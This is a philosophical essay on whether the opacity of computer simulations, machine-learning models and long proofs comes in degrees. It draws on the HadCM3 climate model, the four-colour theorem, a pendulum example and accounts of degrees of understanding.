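# Degrees of opacity in AI and other systems, and how to fix thresholds for understandability

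## What does it mean to call a system opaque?

Opacity, the opposite of transparency, is the difficulty of knowing and understanding why a system produces its outputs. Philosophers of science took up the word to describe computer simulations, and people now also apply it to machine-learning models, very long mathematical proofs and offices of human decision makers. Some laws on AI now require a system to be transparent enough for the people who use it. To apply such a requirement, people need some idea of what opacity is and whether it comes in degrees.

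HadCM3, a climate model that the British Met Office built, is an example of an opaque system. It joins a simulated atmosphere to a simulated ocean, and in one published application it gave a global-average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists know the equations, the starting conditions and the program, but if somebody asks why the figure was 0.44 and not 0.32, they can say little more than that they got this number when they ran the model. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses the case to ask exactly what is missing from their understanding. How easy a model is to understand is a separate matter from whether its results are correct.

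### Humphreys's two definitions

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gave the two definitions from which most later discussion starts. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t exactly when at least one of its epistemically relevant elements is unknown to X at t. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

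San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that plain opacity depends on what the agent knows. Study can therefore remove it, and a process that is opaque to someone in March may be transparent to the same person in June. Essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes do not change.

Opacity is always relative to somebody. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives the example of the many human computers who produced huge mathematical tables for the new decimal system during the French Revolution. Each of them needed to understand only a small piece of the arithmetic, and the process as a whole could be quite opaque to them. The master mathematician who combined their work could, in principle, check every step. When people call a system opaque without saying to whom, Beisbart suggests taking them to mean opaque to a human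 being, or to a scientist of average ability.

Humphreys held that the opacity of computer simulations is essential, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Climate models like HadCM3 have simulated 400 years in half-hour steps, which comes to about seven million steps, each with a great many calculations. Humphreys also thought this opacity was new, because theoretical scientists before the 1940s could not automate the route from a theory to its application, so no part of that route was completely inaccessible to them. He added that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations.

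He left open what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". In a footnote, he wrote that this depends on the kind of process, and that even in a mathematical proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

### A proof that nobody can check by hand

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) filled the gap by treating the process as a justification, meaning an argument that moves in steps from premises to a conclusion. The relevant elements are then the steps of the argument, and a person can fail to know them in two ways. She may have no access to them, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all against the rules in the time she has. A process is opaque to her when she "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the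 steps".

How much someone must check to understand a system depends on what they already know. A machine-code program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits, because they can justify each step without rechecking the components they already know.

The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem. According to Appel and Haken, Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map on a sheet of paper so that countries with a common border had different colours. Appel and Haken solved the problem with a computer 124 years later. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and argued that Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable.

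The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of small patterns of neighbouring countries, called configurations, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that every configuration on the list is *reducible*, which means that where it occurs, one can colour a smaller map with four colours and adapt the colouring to the larger one. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot contain any configuration on the list, but it also must contain one, so no such map exists.

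The trouble is the length of the list. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), it held 1,834 configurations until its makers found that they could drop 352, leaving 1,482. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the makers' inventory of what a reader has to face: 50 pages of text and diagrams, another 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

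A simpler proof from the 1990s needs only 633 configurations. But Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that a configuration with a ring of 14 countries around it has about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 are that size. Those 137 alone have about 2.7 billion cases, which would take a person about 87 years to check at one per second without stopping.

In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result with a list of more than 8,200 configurations. They note that every correct proof so far has relied on machine checks that people could not realistically do reliably by hand. The philosopher Paul Teller objected to Tymoczko that Appel and Haken had surveyed all their configurations, with a computer's help. If he is right, what counts as surveyable depends on which tools a reader may use.

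### Where does one element end and the next begin?

Beisbart has two criticisms of these accounts. One is directed at Humphreys and concerns the "relevant elements". A simulation can be divided into elements in many ways. On a coarse description, it is one computation that gives an approximate solution to some equations. A finer description has a separate computation for each position or velocity at each moment, and a still finer one has a computation for every call of a function in the programming language.

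If a simulation is divided into large pieces, they are clearly relevant, but there are few enough that a scientist can know the result of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If the pieces are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant, and only ignorance of relevant pieces makes a simulation opaque. Whether the simulation counts as opaque therefore depends on how finely it is divided. Letting the agent's own interests settle what is relevant does not solve this problem, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who did not care how it worked.

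Inoue and colleagues' proof of the four-colour theorem has the same problem. They say that they use a computer where the code for a case analysis is simpler to understand than the same analysis by hand, and they intend people to read, understand and verify everything except the running of the programs. A patient mathematician can therefore follow the proof at the level of its algorithms, but no one could check it case by case, because there are more than 2<sup>100</sup> neighbourhoods to consider before the program sorts them into groups.

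Durán and Formanek escape this difficulty, as Beisbart grants. However one slices a large simulation, nobody can check the whole of it by hand.

### Checking every step is not yet understanding

The other criticism applies to both definitions. Beisbart argues that being unable to check a simulation by hand is just the well-known problem of verification, making sure that a program solves its equations correctly. Modellers usually handle this by running the program on problems whose answers they already know. However thoroughly a program has been tested this way, someone could still not understand why it produced a given outcome.

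To show this, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked every one. At a certain step the variable *v* is larger than 1 because, one step earlier, *v* was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were each larger than 0.1. Susan knows all of these facts, but in Beisbart's view it does not follow that she knows the earlier values are the *reason* for the later one. Nor can she say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong, because that requires a different calculation, which she has not done.

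The point about reasons is open to doubt. Checking a step means applying a rule to earlier values, so anyone who does it has presumably noticed which values went in. But Susan learns only local connections this way. She can understand each of millions of them and still not know why the result was 0.44, just as someone can follow every move of a chess game without knowing why White lost. Regardless of these points, she still cannot say what would have happened otherwise.

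Mathematicians had met the same gap. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He may have underrated the doubts. Gonthier was bothered that one could reasonably check the text of the earlier proofs by inspection but not their code. In 2005 he completed a formal proof, in which a program checks every logical step. This made the theorem more certain but did not reduce the number of cases for a human reader. Yet he also reports that spelling out each step gave him new insight into how the proof works, so checking can bring some understanding.

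Philosophers describe the gap as one between *knowing why* and *understanding why*. To know why something happened is to have the explanation, which a person can get by taking somebody else's word for it. Beisbart thinks it is not too hard to know why the model gave 0.44 metres, because it started in a certain state, it follows certain equations, and tests give good grounds for believing that the program solves them properly. Understanding why also requires grasping how the outcome depends on its explanation, including what would follow if things were slightly different. The philosopher Alison Hills has listed the abilities involved. In this case, they would include working out how far the figure would have moved if the modellers had treated clouds in another way, and what they would have had to change to get 0.32.

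No one can work that out from the equations. The scientists can change the model and run it again, and they do, but they learn the answer to only one such question from each run. On one chip, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate a month, so a run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days.

### Opacity as resistance

Beisbart therefore starts again from the dictionary, where "opaque" means hard to see through or hard to understand. He proposes that opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding by humans. A disposition is a standing tendency, like the brittleness of a glass that nobody has dropped.

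He does not define opacity as a mere lack of knowledge. Someone who has never opened her washing machine's manual does not understand the machine, but that does not make it opaque if nothing prevents her from understanding it. Defining opacity as the impossibility of understanding would be too strong, since no one could then ever overcome it. Resistance to understanding can be weak or strong, and his definition allows for degrees.

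On this account, the number of steps is one of several causes of opacity. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, has very simple rules, but people still find it hard to understand how its outcomes arise. The account also applies beyond simulations. Beisbart notes that it fits well with the researcher Jenna Burrell's 2016 remark about machine learning that people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have any concrete sense of how or why the algorithm reached it.

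### Secrecy is a different problem

People may also fail to understand a system because somebody is hiding it or because its owner has never published the details. Some writers call this opacity too, but publishing the details does not necessarily make the system easier to understand. Inoue and colleagues have put their code and input files online, and any sceptical reader can run them in a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. Those readers still cannot survey the steps. A secret rule can also be easy to understand, such as a bank's undisclosed policy of turning down everyone below a certain income.

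Users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often face both problems at once. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey in real time the steps that lead to an output. The engineers have access to the model, so secrecy cannot be the obstacle for them.

Engineers often call a model *interpretable* when a person can follow its workings directly, as with a short table of points, and *explainable* when another method can give an account of its outputs afterwards. Many writers, however, treat the two words as synonyms.

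## Is opacity a matter of degree or all or nothing?

Humphreys's wording does not obviously allow for degrees of opacity, although people often say that one system is more opaque than another. A process is opaque to an agent in exactly the same sense whether she is ignorant of one of its relevant elements or a million of them. Essential opacity seems to leave even less room for degrees, because a process is essentially opaque when human beings cannot know all its relevant elements, and either they can or they cannot.

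But a yes-or-no term can depend on a quantity. A car is either over the speed limit or not, yet drivers exceed the limit by different amounts. Similarly, an agent who does not know every relevant element may be unaware of two of them or two million. San Pedro finds nothing in the two definitions that requires opacity to be all or nothing, and he notes that Humphreys himself contrasted "partially" opaque processes with "fully" opaque ones. Humphreys did not say how to count the elements, though, so his definitions allow degrees of opacity but give no way to measure them.

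Schliesser words the definition differently, but his version also depends on a quantity. He calls a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. A calculation that takes a week to check is therefore opaque to an official who must decide by tonight but transparent to one who has a month. A process is still either opaque or not, but which it is depends on how long the checking takes.

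### Opacity that no amount of skill removes

Some philosophers describe kinds of opacity that would remain no matter how clever or well trained people became. These kinds, at least, might seem to be all or nothing.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from an agent's limits and does not change when those limits do. He calls it agent-neutral or agent-independent. This claim is about where opacity comes from, and it is compatible with degrees, just as fog obscures a road for every driver but can be thin or thick.

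Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, extend Humphreys's idea of essential opacity to every possible agent. They call a process *fundamentally* opaque if every agent, whatever its nature, always lacks some relevant information about it.

Without the term for the agent's nature, fundamental opacity can be written as ∀X ∀t ∃i (R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)), where R means that the piece of information i is relevant to agent X at time t, and K means that X knows it at t. The formula is true if each agent lacks only one relevant piece, not necessarily the same one, and it is also true if every agent lacks nearly all of them. A fundamentally opaque process could therefore be almost transparent or almost completely opaque.

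To find out whether such processes exist, Boge and Grünke use a thought experiment from the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence so vast that nothing would be uncertain to it. This "demon" could work through every step of a climate simulation. It could also retrace the training of a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples, because programmers fix the rules of the training in advance. The opacity of both is therefore only *contingent*, meaning that it depends on the limits of the agents who study them.

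Boge and Grünke find a different candidate for fundamental opacity in particle physics. Physicists use neural networks to pick out collisions that may involve a new particle, but a network that does this well does not supply a theory of that particle. Boge and Grünke suspect that no step-by-step method leads from the network's output to the right theory, so even the demon might be unable to find it, though they do not claim to have settled the matter.

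People may be able to reduce opacity that they cannot eliminate, if tests can rule out some of the possible theories. The physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained networks to recognise a hypothetical heavy particle in simulated collisions. They then adjusted the data so that the networks could no longer use one physical quantity, and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing information about mass left a network guessing. For another, the networks still did better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off. Boge and Grünke accept that such tests narrow down the possible theories, although they never single one out.

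In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes shallow, standard and deep opacity. In the shallow case, which is mostly secrecy, a bank's customer does not know why the bank refused her a credit card, but the bank could find out. In the standard case, the experts who built the system do not know either. Müller calls standard opacity "more opaque" than shallow opacity because it affects experts too, but this ranks the cases only by how many people do not understand the decision. The customer may understand equally little in both.

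Deep opacity concerns what a collection of data might reveal. No expert can know what future methods will extract from it, or what will emerge when somebody combines it with other data. For example, a person's nationality may reveal very little, unless she is the only one in the collection who has it. Müller thinks that nobody can remove this opacity. But his claim is about what people could learn from the data, and one can accept it without taking any view on how hard it is to understand why a system produced an output.

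Deep opacity also varies with the data. Müller describes a survey method in which half of the respondents, chosen by chance, such as a coin toss, answer at random and the other half answer truthfully. Researchers can still learn about the whole group, but nobody can be sure that any one answer is true. The experts still cannot list everything the data might show, but they can rule out some of it.

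### Varying the time, the agent and the process

San Pedro's 2024 article in *Teorema* argues that opacity comes in degrees because it can vary with the time, the agent and the process. Someone who studies a process knows more about it in June than she did in March, so it seems wrong to say that it is equally opaque to her in both months. Two people may know different amounts about the same process at the same moment. They may also have different capacities, which extends the argument to essential opacity. Finally, two processes may both be opaque to one person at the same moment, but to different degrees.

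The variation between people shows that opacity is relative, but not that it comes in degrees, which is what San Pedro needs. A relative property can be all or nothing. A man can be an uncle to one child and not to another, for example, but being an uncle doesn't come in degrees. Someone who thinks that opacity is all or nothing can therefore accept that a proof is opaque to a student and transparent to her professor.

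Change over time also fails to show that opacity comes in degrees if the process goes from opaque to transparent, since an all-or-nothing property can change too, as when a lamp is switched on. The argument looks stronger if the student has learned half of what there is to know, but then the change is in the student. We can say that she has overcome half of the difficulty without saying that the process has become less difficult.

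Comparing two processes for one person at one time avoids these problems, because nothing about the person changes. For example, a mathematician who wants to check the four-colour theorem by hand cannot survey either the proof with 1,482 configurations or the later one with 633, so both are opaque to her. But the later proof has fewer configurations to work through, so it makes sense to call it less opaque.

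Someone could still reply that both proofs are simply opaque and that the number of configurations is a separate matter. The disagreement is then partly about how to use the word "opaque". But an all-or-nothing word doesn't help scientists much, because nearly every simulation they run would count as opaque, and they couldn't say that a change to a model had made it less so.

### A floor under opacity

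San Pedro adds that an agent's nature limits how much it can reduce a process's opacity. People can make a process less opaque by studying it, but for some processes their capacities prevent them from removing all of the opacity.

Essential opacity can be a claim of impossibility and still allow for degrees, just as temperature has degrees even though physicists cannot cool anything to absolute zero. A process is essentially opaque to a person if its floor, the lowest opacity it could have for her, is anywhere above zero. If she could learn all but one of the relevant elements, the process would be essentially opaque to her but very nearly transparent.

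The height of the floor depends on what help the agent may have. Boge and Grünke point out that people can divide the work among themselves, put their results into a more accessible form and use devices they understand well enough. Their example is the software that simulates collisions for ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A full simulation can depend on about a million lines of code, and presumably nobody will ever go through all of them alone. But the roughly 250,000 lines specific to the ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, and the team automatically tests the parts and how they work together.

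Boge and Grünke think that the physicists achieve a fair amount of transparency, though they admit that the documentation is often sloppy and some sources of error remain obscure. The floor on opacity is therefore lower for a physicist in a well-organised team than for the same physicist working alone, even though her nature has not changed.

### The pendulum

San Pedro's main example is a simple pendulum, a weight that swings on a rod of length L. Let θ be the angle between the rod and the vertical, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The motion follows the equation

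d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This means the weight always accelerates back towards the lowest point, in proportion to the sine of the angle. The sine makes the equation non-linear, and San Pedro writes that standard analytic methods cannot solve it. A computer can solve it approximately. The program works out the acceleration from the angle and speed at one moment, uses it to find the angle and speed a tiny fraction of a second later, and repeats. After thousands of rounds, the user has a long table of positions, but she cannot see from it how the time of a swing depends on the length of the rod. By Humphreys's standard, this process is essentially opaque, like any other simulation.

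Now suppose that the pendulum swings only a little. With the angle in radians, one can write the sine as a sum:

sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120 − …

When θ is small, all the terms after the first are tiny. Leaving them out gives a simpler equation,

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0,

and this one has an easy exact solution. If someone lets the weight go from rest at an angle θ₀, then

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t).

Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by differentiating twice. The cosine repeats whenever √(g/L) t grows by 2π, so the period, the time for one swing there and back, is 2π√(L/g). For a rod of one metre, that is about two seconds. The formula also applies to other pendulums. A rod four times as long doubles the period, and a heavier weight doesn't change it.

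San Pedro calls this second process fully transparent. Because an expert has used a piece of mathematics to turn an opaque simulation into a transparent one, San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque.

The simplification makes the formula less accurate. If the pendulum swings out to 10 degrees, its true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives, and after about 260 swings the weight's predicted position is on the wrong side. At 60 degrees, the true period is about 7.3% longer, and the predicted position is on the wrong side after seven swings.

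San Pedro also does not mention that the original equation has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions. He takes a process to be fully transparent when it involves only equations that people can solve analytically, so by his test the full pendulum would be transparent too, even without the small-angle approximation. Yet most people would learn far less from an elliptic function than from a cosine. Exact solutions vary in how much they help a reader, so the existence of one is not a good test of transparency.

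There is another gap in the example. It goes straight from an opaque process to a transparent one, so by itself it does not show that there is anything in between. But it is easy to add a middle case. One can correct the simple formula for the size of the swing by multiplying it by (1 + θ₀²/16). For a rod of one metre, the results are:

| Largest angle | Simple formula | Corrected formula | True period |
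|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 2.010 s |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.144 s | 2.153 s |

The corrected formula is slightly harder to take in than the simple one, but a reader can still see from it that wider swings take longer, and roughly by how much. This would be much harder to learn from a table of thousands of positions. For the same reader at the same time, the corrected formula is therefore more opaque than the simple one and less opaque than the step-by-step simulation.

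### Did the opacity go away or only move?

One might object that a problem with an exact solution no longer needs a computer simulation, so the expert has not made any simulation transparent. San Pedro replies that people often use "simulation" for the whole job of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating results and displaying them, and that simplifying the pendulum is part of that job. He adds that anyone who wants a table of positions must also calculate numbers from the cosine. In his view, solving the original equation differs only in that it may take more steps, computer time or effort. But Humphreys called simulations opaque largely because they have so many steps, so for opacity this is a large difference.

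The expert has changed the system, and that matters more than the choice of word. The simplified equation describes a pendulum that accelerates back in exact proportion to its angle, which no real pendulum quite does. At 10 degrees the two pendulums behave so similarly that, for most purposes, an explanation of one will do for the other, but at 60 degrees they differ too much for that. Someone who asks why the real pendulum takes 2.15 seconds gets a clear explanation of why a different one takes 2.01, and the simulation of wide swings remains as opaque as before.

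San Pedro also considers whether the opacity has just moved into the expert's knowledge. A student who replaces sin θ with θ because her teacher told her to can follow everything after that step, but she cannot justify the step itself. San Pedro suggests that this is closer to plain opacity than to essential opacity, because nothing in the student's nature prevents her from justifying it. That seems right for the pendulum, since she can calculate that the first term she left out, θ³/6, is only about half a per cent of the sine at 10 degrees.

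In larger simulations, the expert's contribution may be much harder to understand. According to Boge and Grünke, some parts of the ATLAS detector simulation are formulas with free parameters, which physicists adjusted to fit measurements. They do this where the interactions are too complex or they do not know exactly what the material contains. Such a formula can make the program simpler, but it does not explain the behaviour it reproduces.

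Simplifying can also make a model less reliable. San Pedro expects a trade-off, in which modellers who use expert knowledge to reduce opacity may become less certain that the model still fits its subject. The balance can change, as it does with the pendulum, where the same simplification causes almost no error at 10 degrees but a serious one at 60.

### Beisbart's graded definition

Beisbart builds degrees into the definition itself, which has two clauses:

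1. A single application of a method, such as one run of a simulation, is opaque to the extent that average scientists in the default setting find it hard to know and understand why the outcome arose.
2. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are opaque.

In Beisbart's default setting, scientists have built the simulation and run it for the first time. They know its variables, the model behind it and how the program works. He leaves out scientists who have already improved their understanding a great deal, for example by running the simulation many times. He treats opacity as a matter of degree because understanding is also a matter of degree. A scientist may be able to work out how the outcome would change in some circumstances but not in others.

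Beisbart needs the second clause because one program can have both easy and hard applications. If someone starts a pendulum program with the weight hanging still, the weight will stay still, and anyone can understand why, but this does not make the program transparent. Beisbart counts only typical applications, meaning the intended ones across a realistic range of starting conditions. He excludes special cases like this one, which make up a vanishingly small part of that range.

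Beisbart fixes both the kind of person and the moment, so only the method varies between comparisons, which lets them show degrees of opacity. A scientist who has run a model a hundred times understands it better, but on this definition the model is no less opaque. The definition also doesn't require anyone to divide a process into elements and count them. People can use it to ask whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, a question Beisbart leaves to later research. To classify a method simply as "opaque", he adds a standard that depends on the context.

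He does not say exactly what average abilities are, but he thinks this makes no difference in practice because simulations are opaque wherever one sets the average. That is a good answer for climate models, but not for comparing simulations that are closer in opacity. The average physicist may find a simulation of colliding gases easier to understand than a simulation of voters, while the average political scientist may find it harder.

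Beisbart also says that whatever is difficult for scientists will be difficult for laypeople. This is plausible, but the reverse is not true. A scientist may easily understand a bank's scoring formula that is opaque to the person applying for the loan.

"Difficult" is vague as well. Beisbart treats knowing why and understanding why as one joint task, but a method may make the first easy and the second very hard, and he gives no rule for combining the two difficulties. A task can also be difficult because it takes a long time, requires years of training or uses a lot of computing power. Beisbart counts expensive computer time as a difficulty but leaves open whether a scientist and her computer might together count as one agent. If they do, she can rerun the model to find out what would have happened if things had been different, and its opacity to her will depend partly on how much computer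 time she can get.

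## How do degrees of opacity relate to degrees of understanding?

Beisbart defines opacity as the difficulty of knowing and understanding why an outcome arose, and he thinks opacity comes in degrees because understanding does. To assess this claim, we need to know what it means to understand something better or worse. Nearly all philosophers who write about understanding accept that it has degrees, but they disagree about how to grade it.

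### Three ways to grade understanding

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, sorts proposals about degrees of understanding into three strategies. Some philosophers start from the minimum a person needs to understand something at all, and then describe how she could improve on that. Stephen Grimm, for example, begins with a kind of understanding that young children and higher animals can have, which consists in reliably grasping what depends on what. Others start from the best possible understanding of a thing and grade people by how close they come to it. Baumberger prefers to define degrees directly, by listing the respects in which one person's understanding can be better than another's, without fixing either end of the scale.

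He thinks a minimum for understanding will contain either too little or too much. Adults, unlike animals, can put into words how one thing depends on another. If the minimum leaves this ability out, it is unclear why having it counts as better understanding rather than understanding plus something else. If the minimum includes everything that can make understanding better, hardly anyone will reach it.

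He worries about a maximum because the best understanding may not be the same kind of thing in every case. If people can understand some things that have no explanation, for instance, then knowing the best explanation cannot be the maximum for those things.

### Grasp, fit with the facts and justification

On Baumberger's own definition, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if she is committed to the theory, meaning that she is prepared to rely on it for certain purposes even if she knows that parts of it are false. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she grasps the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. He uses "theory" broadly, to include things like a climate model or a history of the First World War.

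To show that each of these matters, he compares climate scientists who differ in only one respect:

- **Grasp.** Two scientists can both run the same model and interpret its results. One of them has experimented with models for so long that she can also estimate how the results would change if part of the model were different. The other has to run it to find out.
- **Fit with the facts.** Older climate models cover the physics of the air, oceans, ice and land, but scientists mostly have to feed in the greenhouse gas concentrations. Newer ones add the carbon and sulphur cycles, so they can simulate how a changing climate affects those concentrations. Baumberger thinks this improves scientists' understanding of climate change even if their predictions get no better.
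- **Justification.** One scientist can judge for herself how well the model matches the data and other models, while the other has to take her colleagues' word for it.

Climate models that include more processes may fit the climate better, but they are often harder to grasp. Baumberger offers no formula for weighing fit against ease of grasping, because the right balance depends on the purpose. Students may learn more from a simple model that they can use well, whereas someone who needs reliable projections for one region will want a more detailed one.

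Baumberger's scale measures how well people understand the climate through a model. He distinguishes this from understanding the model itself, which is what opacity concerns. One kind of understanding can increase while the other decreases. For example, adding the carbon cycle to a model may help scientists understand the climate while making the model more opaque.

His three dimensions can still apply to opacity if we treat the simulation as the thing to be understood. The "theory" is then a scientist's account of why HadCM3 gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, and it has to fit the facts about the program. That account could be correct even if the real sea rose by a different amount.

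### Measuring from a maximum

Kelp (2015) says in *Understanding Phenomena* that someone understands a phenomenon as well as possible if she knows everything there is to know about it and her knowledge is maximally well connected. On his account, the closer a person comes to this, the better she understands the phenomenon.

He requires the connections because people can know a great deal and understand little. The usual example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* also gives, is a student who has merely memorised the facts in a textbook. Kelp's own example is a piece of blue litmus paper that turns red when somebody applies a substance to it. A man knows four things:

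1. The substance made the paper turn red.
2. Acids, and only acids, turn blue litmus paper red.
3. The substance is an acid.
4. The substance made the paper turn red because it is an acid.

Normally we would say he understands the event fairly well. But suppose he heard each fact from a different person in a different language. He speaks all four languages but has not yet put the facts together. In that case, Kelp thinks, he has little or no understanding of what happened, and learning every other fact about it in the same way would hardly help. For his knowledge to be well connected, he has to base his beliefs on one another in the right way. For instance, he should believe the substance is an acid because the first two facts imply it, and not just because somebody told him.

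The example is not entirely convincing. The fourth fact already states the explanation, so it seems harsh to say that someone who knows it understands almost nothing. But the man cannot yet use what he knows. He is in much the same position as Beisbart's Susan, who had checked every step of a simulation without seeing how the steps fitted together.

Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, proposes a different ideal, knowing a good and correct explanation. He was responding to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who had argued that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. One of Lipton's examples was Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavy bodies fell faster than light ones, a light body tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy one alone, so they should also fall faster. This is a contradiction,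 so the rate of fall cannot depend on weight. According to Lipton, someone who follows the argument understands why weight makes no difference, although she has learned only that the alternative is impossible. Khalifa agrees that she has some understanding, but claims there is always an explanation that would give her more.

Kelp replies with the example of a student who first learns the correct explanation of how bodies fall. She then hears Aristotle's explanation, which makes the rate of fall depend on weight, and cannot tell which is right. Finally, she learns Galileo's argument and can reject Aristotle's explanation. Kelp finds it very plausible that the student understands falling better at the end than at the beginning, even though she knew the same correct explanation throughout. So knowing even the best and most complete explanation cannot be the maximum degree of understanding.

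Khalifa argued that people do not know an explanation unless they can rule out its rivals, since otherwise they have only made a lucky guess. But Kelp points out that people learn many explanations from reliable teachers before they have heard of any rival, and it would be strange to deny that they know them. Khalifa's later work partly answers this objection. De Regt and Höhl, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, describe a scale in his 2017 book that runs from minimal understanding, through everyday understanding and that of a typical scientist, to the ideal. People move up it by grasping more of the explanations and how they are related, and by comparing them with alternatives, as Kelp's student does.

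Starting from a maximum helps philosophers notice ways in which understanding can improve. Hubert and Malfatti (2023) do so for this reason in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, although they object that Kelp's maximum is too far from scientific practice. They also want the person's knowledge to fit with her other beliefs about the world.

The distance is a greater problem for opacity. Kelp does not say exactly how to measure how far someone is from maximal understanding. Maximal understanding of a run of HadCM3 would presumably require knowing every one of its computations, so the best climate scientist and a first-year student would both be extremely far from it. Asking what each of them can do is a more useful way to tell them apart.

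### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills lists such abilities in her account of understanding why. Beisbart applies her list to HadCM3, but he first has to settle what the explanation of the 0.44 metres is. One could explain the figure by the physics of the computer's circuits or by the program's computations, but nobody could know either explanation in detail. He therefore uses the explanation that scientists can know, which appeals to the model's starting state and its equations.

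| Ability | In the case of HadCM3 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a colleague's account of why the figure was 0.44 m | Easy |
| Explain in one's own words | Give that account oneself | Easy |
| Infer the outcome from the explanation | Conclude that this model, started in this way, gives 0.44 m | Easy after the run |
| Infer a similar outcome from a similar explanation | Work out the figure if the modellers had treated clouds differently | Very hard |
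| Given the outcome, find the explanation | Say what led to 0.44 m | Easy |
| Given a similar outcome, find its explanation | Work out what would have had to change to get 0.32 m | Very hard |

Beisbart treats four of the abilities as uninteresting here, since a scientist who knows why the model gave 0.44 metres only needs to be able to use that knowledge. Beisbart seems to dismiss the third ability too quickly. The scientist can infer the figure from the equations only because the computer has already given it to her. She could not have worked out 0.44 before the run, and she still cannot work out the figure for different clouds.

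The two very hard abilities concern cases that nobody has run. These cases might differ from those already run in their starting conditions, in the model's assumptions, or in how well the program works. Scientists cannot work out the effect of any of these differences by hand.

According to de Regt and Höhl, Khalifa claims that anyone who believes an explanation can also say what would happen if things were different. They doubt this, because a student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit and still have no idea what would happen if someone replaced one of its lights with a resistor.

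### Can scientists just run the model again?

An obvious objection to Beisbart is that climate scientists do not need to calculate anything by hand, because they can change the program and run it again. Collins and colleagues did this with several settings in HadCM3, including one for mixing along certain surfaces in the ocean, to see how the changes affected the simulated climate.

He answers that an inference can be possible and still be difficult. He thinks needing another run is enough to make it difficult, because the scientists may not have the computer time, and if they do, they still have to wait for the result.

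A better version of the objection is that scientists learn from repeated runs. After seeing enough results, they may be able to anticipate the next one, by intuition or because they have found a rule. Beisbart accepts that this helps people overcome opacity, but he doesn't think it shows that the model was easy to understand in the first place. The scientists need several extra runs for every outcome they want to understand. What they learn is also mostly qualitative. They may be able to say that raising a certain setting will increase rainfall, but not by how much. And they learn only about the kinds of change they have tried, which usually don't include things like hardware faults.

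The argument from computing time is convincing for climate models but much less so for small simulations. Someone with a pendulum program could try hundreds of rod lengths in a few minutes, and could then probably predict the next result quite precisely.

But there is another reason to think that reruns are not enough, however easy they are to do. Collins and colleagues found that their changes to the model made little difference to the global mean temperature or to how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that their next step would be to understand *why* the changes were so small. They already knew what would happen if the model were different in several ways, but they did not think that this amounted to understanding. This fits Baumberger's view that a good grasp of a model includes being able to estimate its behaviour without an exact calculation, even though he allows a scientist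 and her computer to count together as the one who understands.

### A barrier and an achievement

It is tempting to treat opacity as the opposite of understanding, so that a system is opaque to the extent that people fail to understand it. But understanding is something that a person achieves, while opacity is a barrier in her way. A high barrier does not mean that nobody has got over it, and a low one does not mean that anybody has tried. All four combinations are possible:

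| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to understand** | A pendulum with small swings, for a student who has worked through the formula | A simple household machine, for an owner who has never opened the manual |
| **Hard to understand** | A climate model, for a scientist who has experimented with it for years | The same model, for a scientist who has just run it for the first time |

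Degrees of opacity and degrees of understanding are still connected. If two equally able people each study a different system for the same amount of time, the one with the more opaque system will usually understand less. But people differ in ability and rarely spend the same amount of time.

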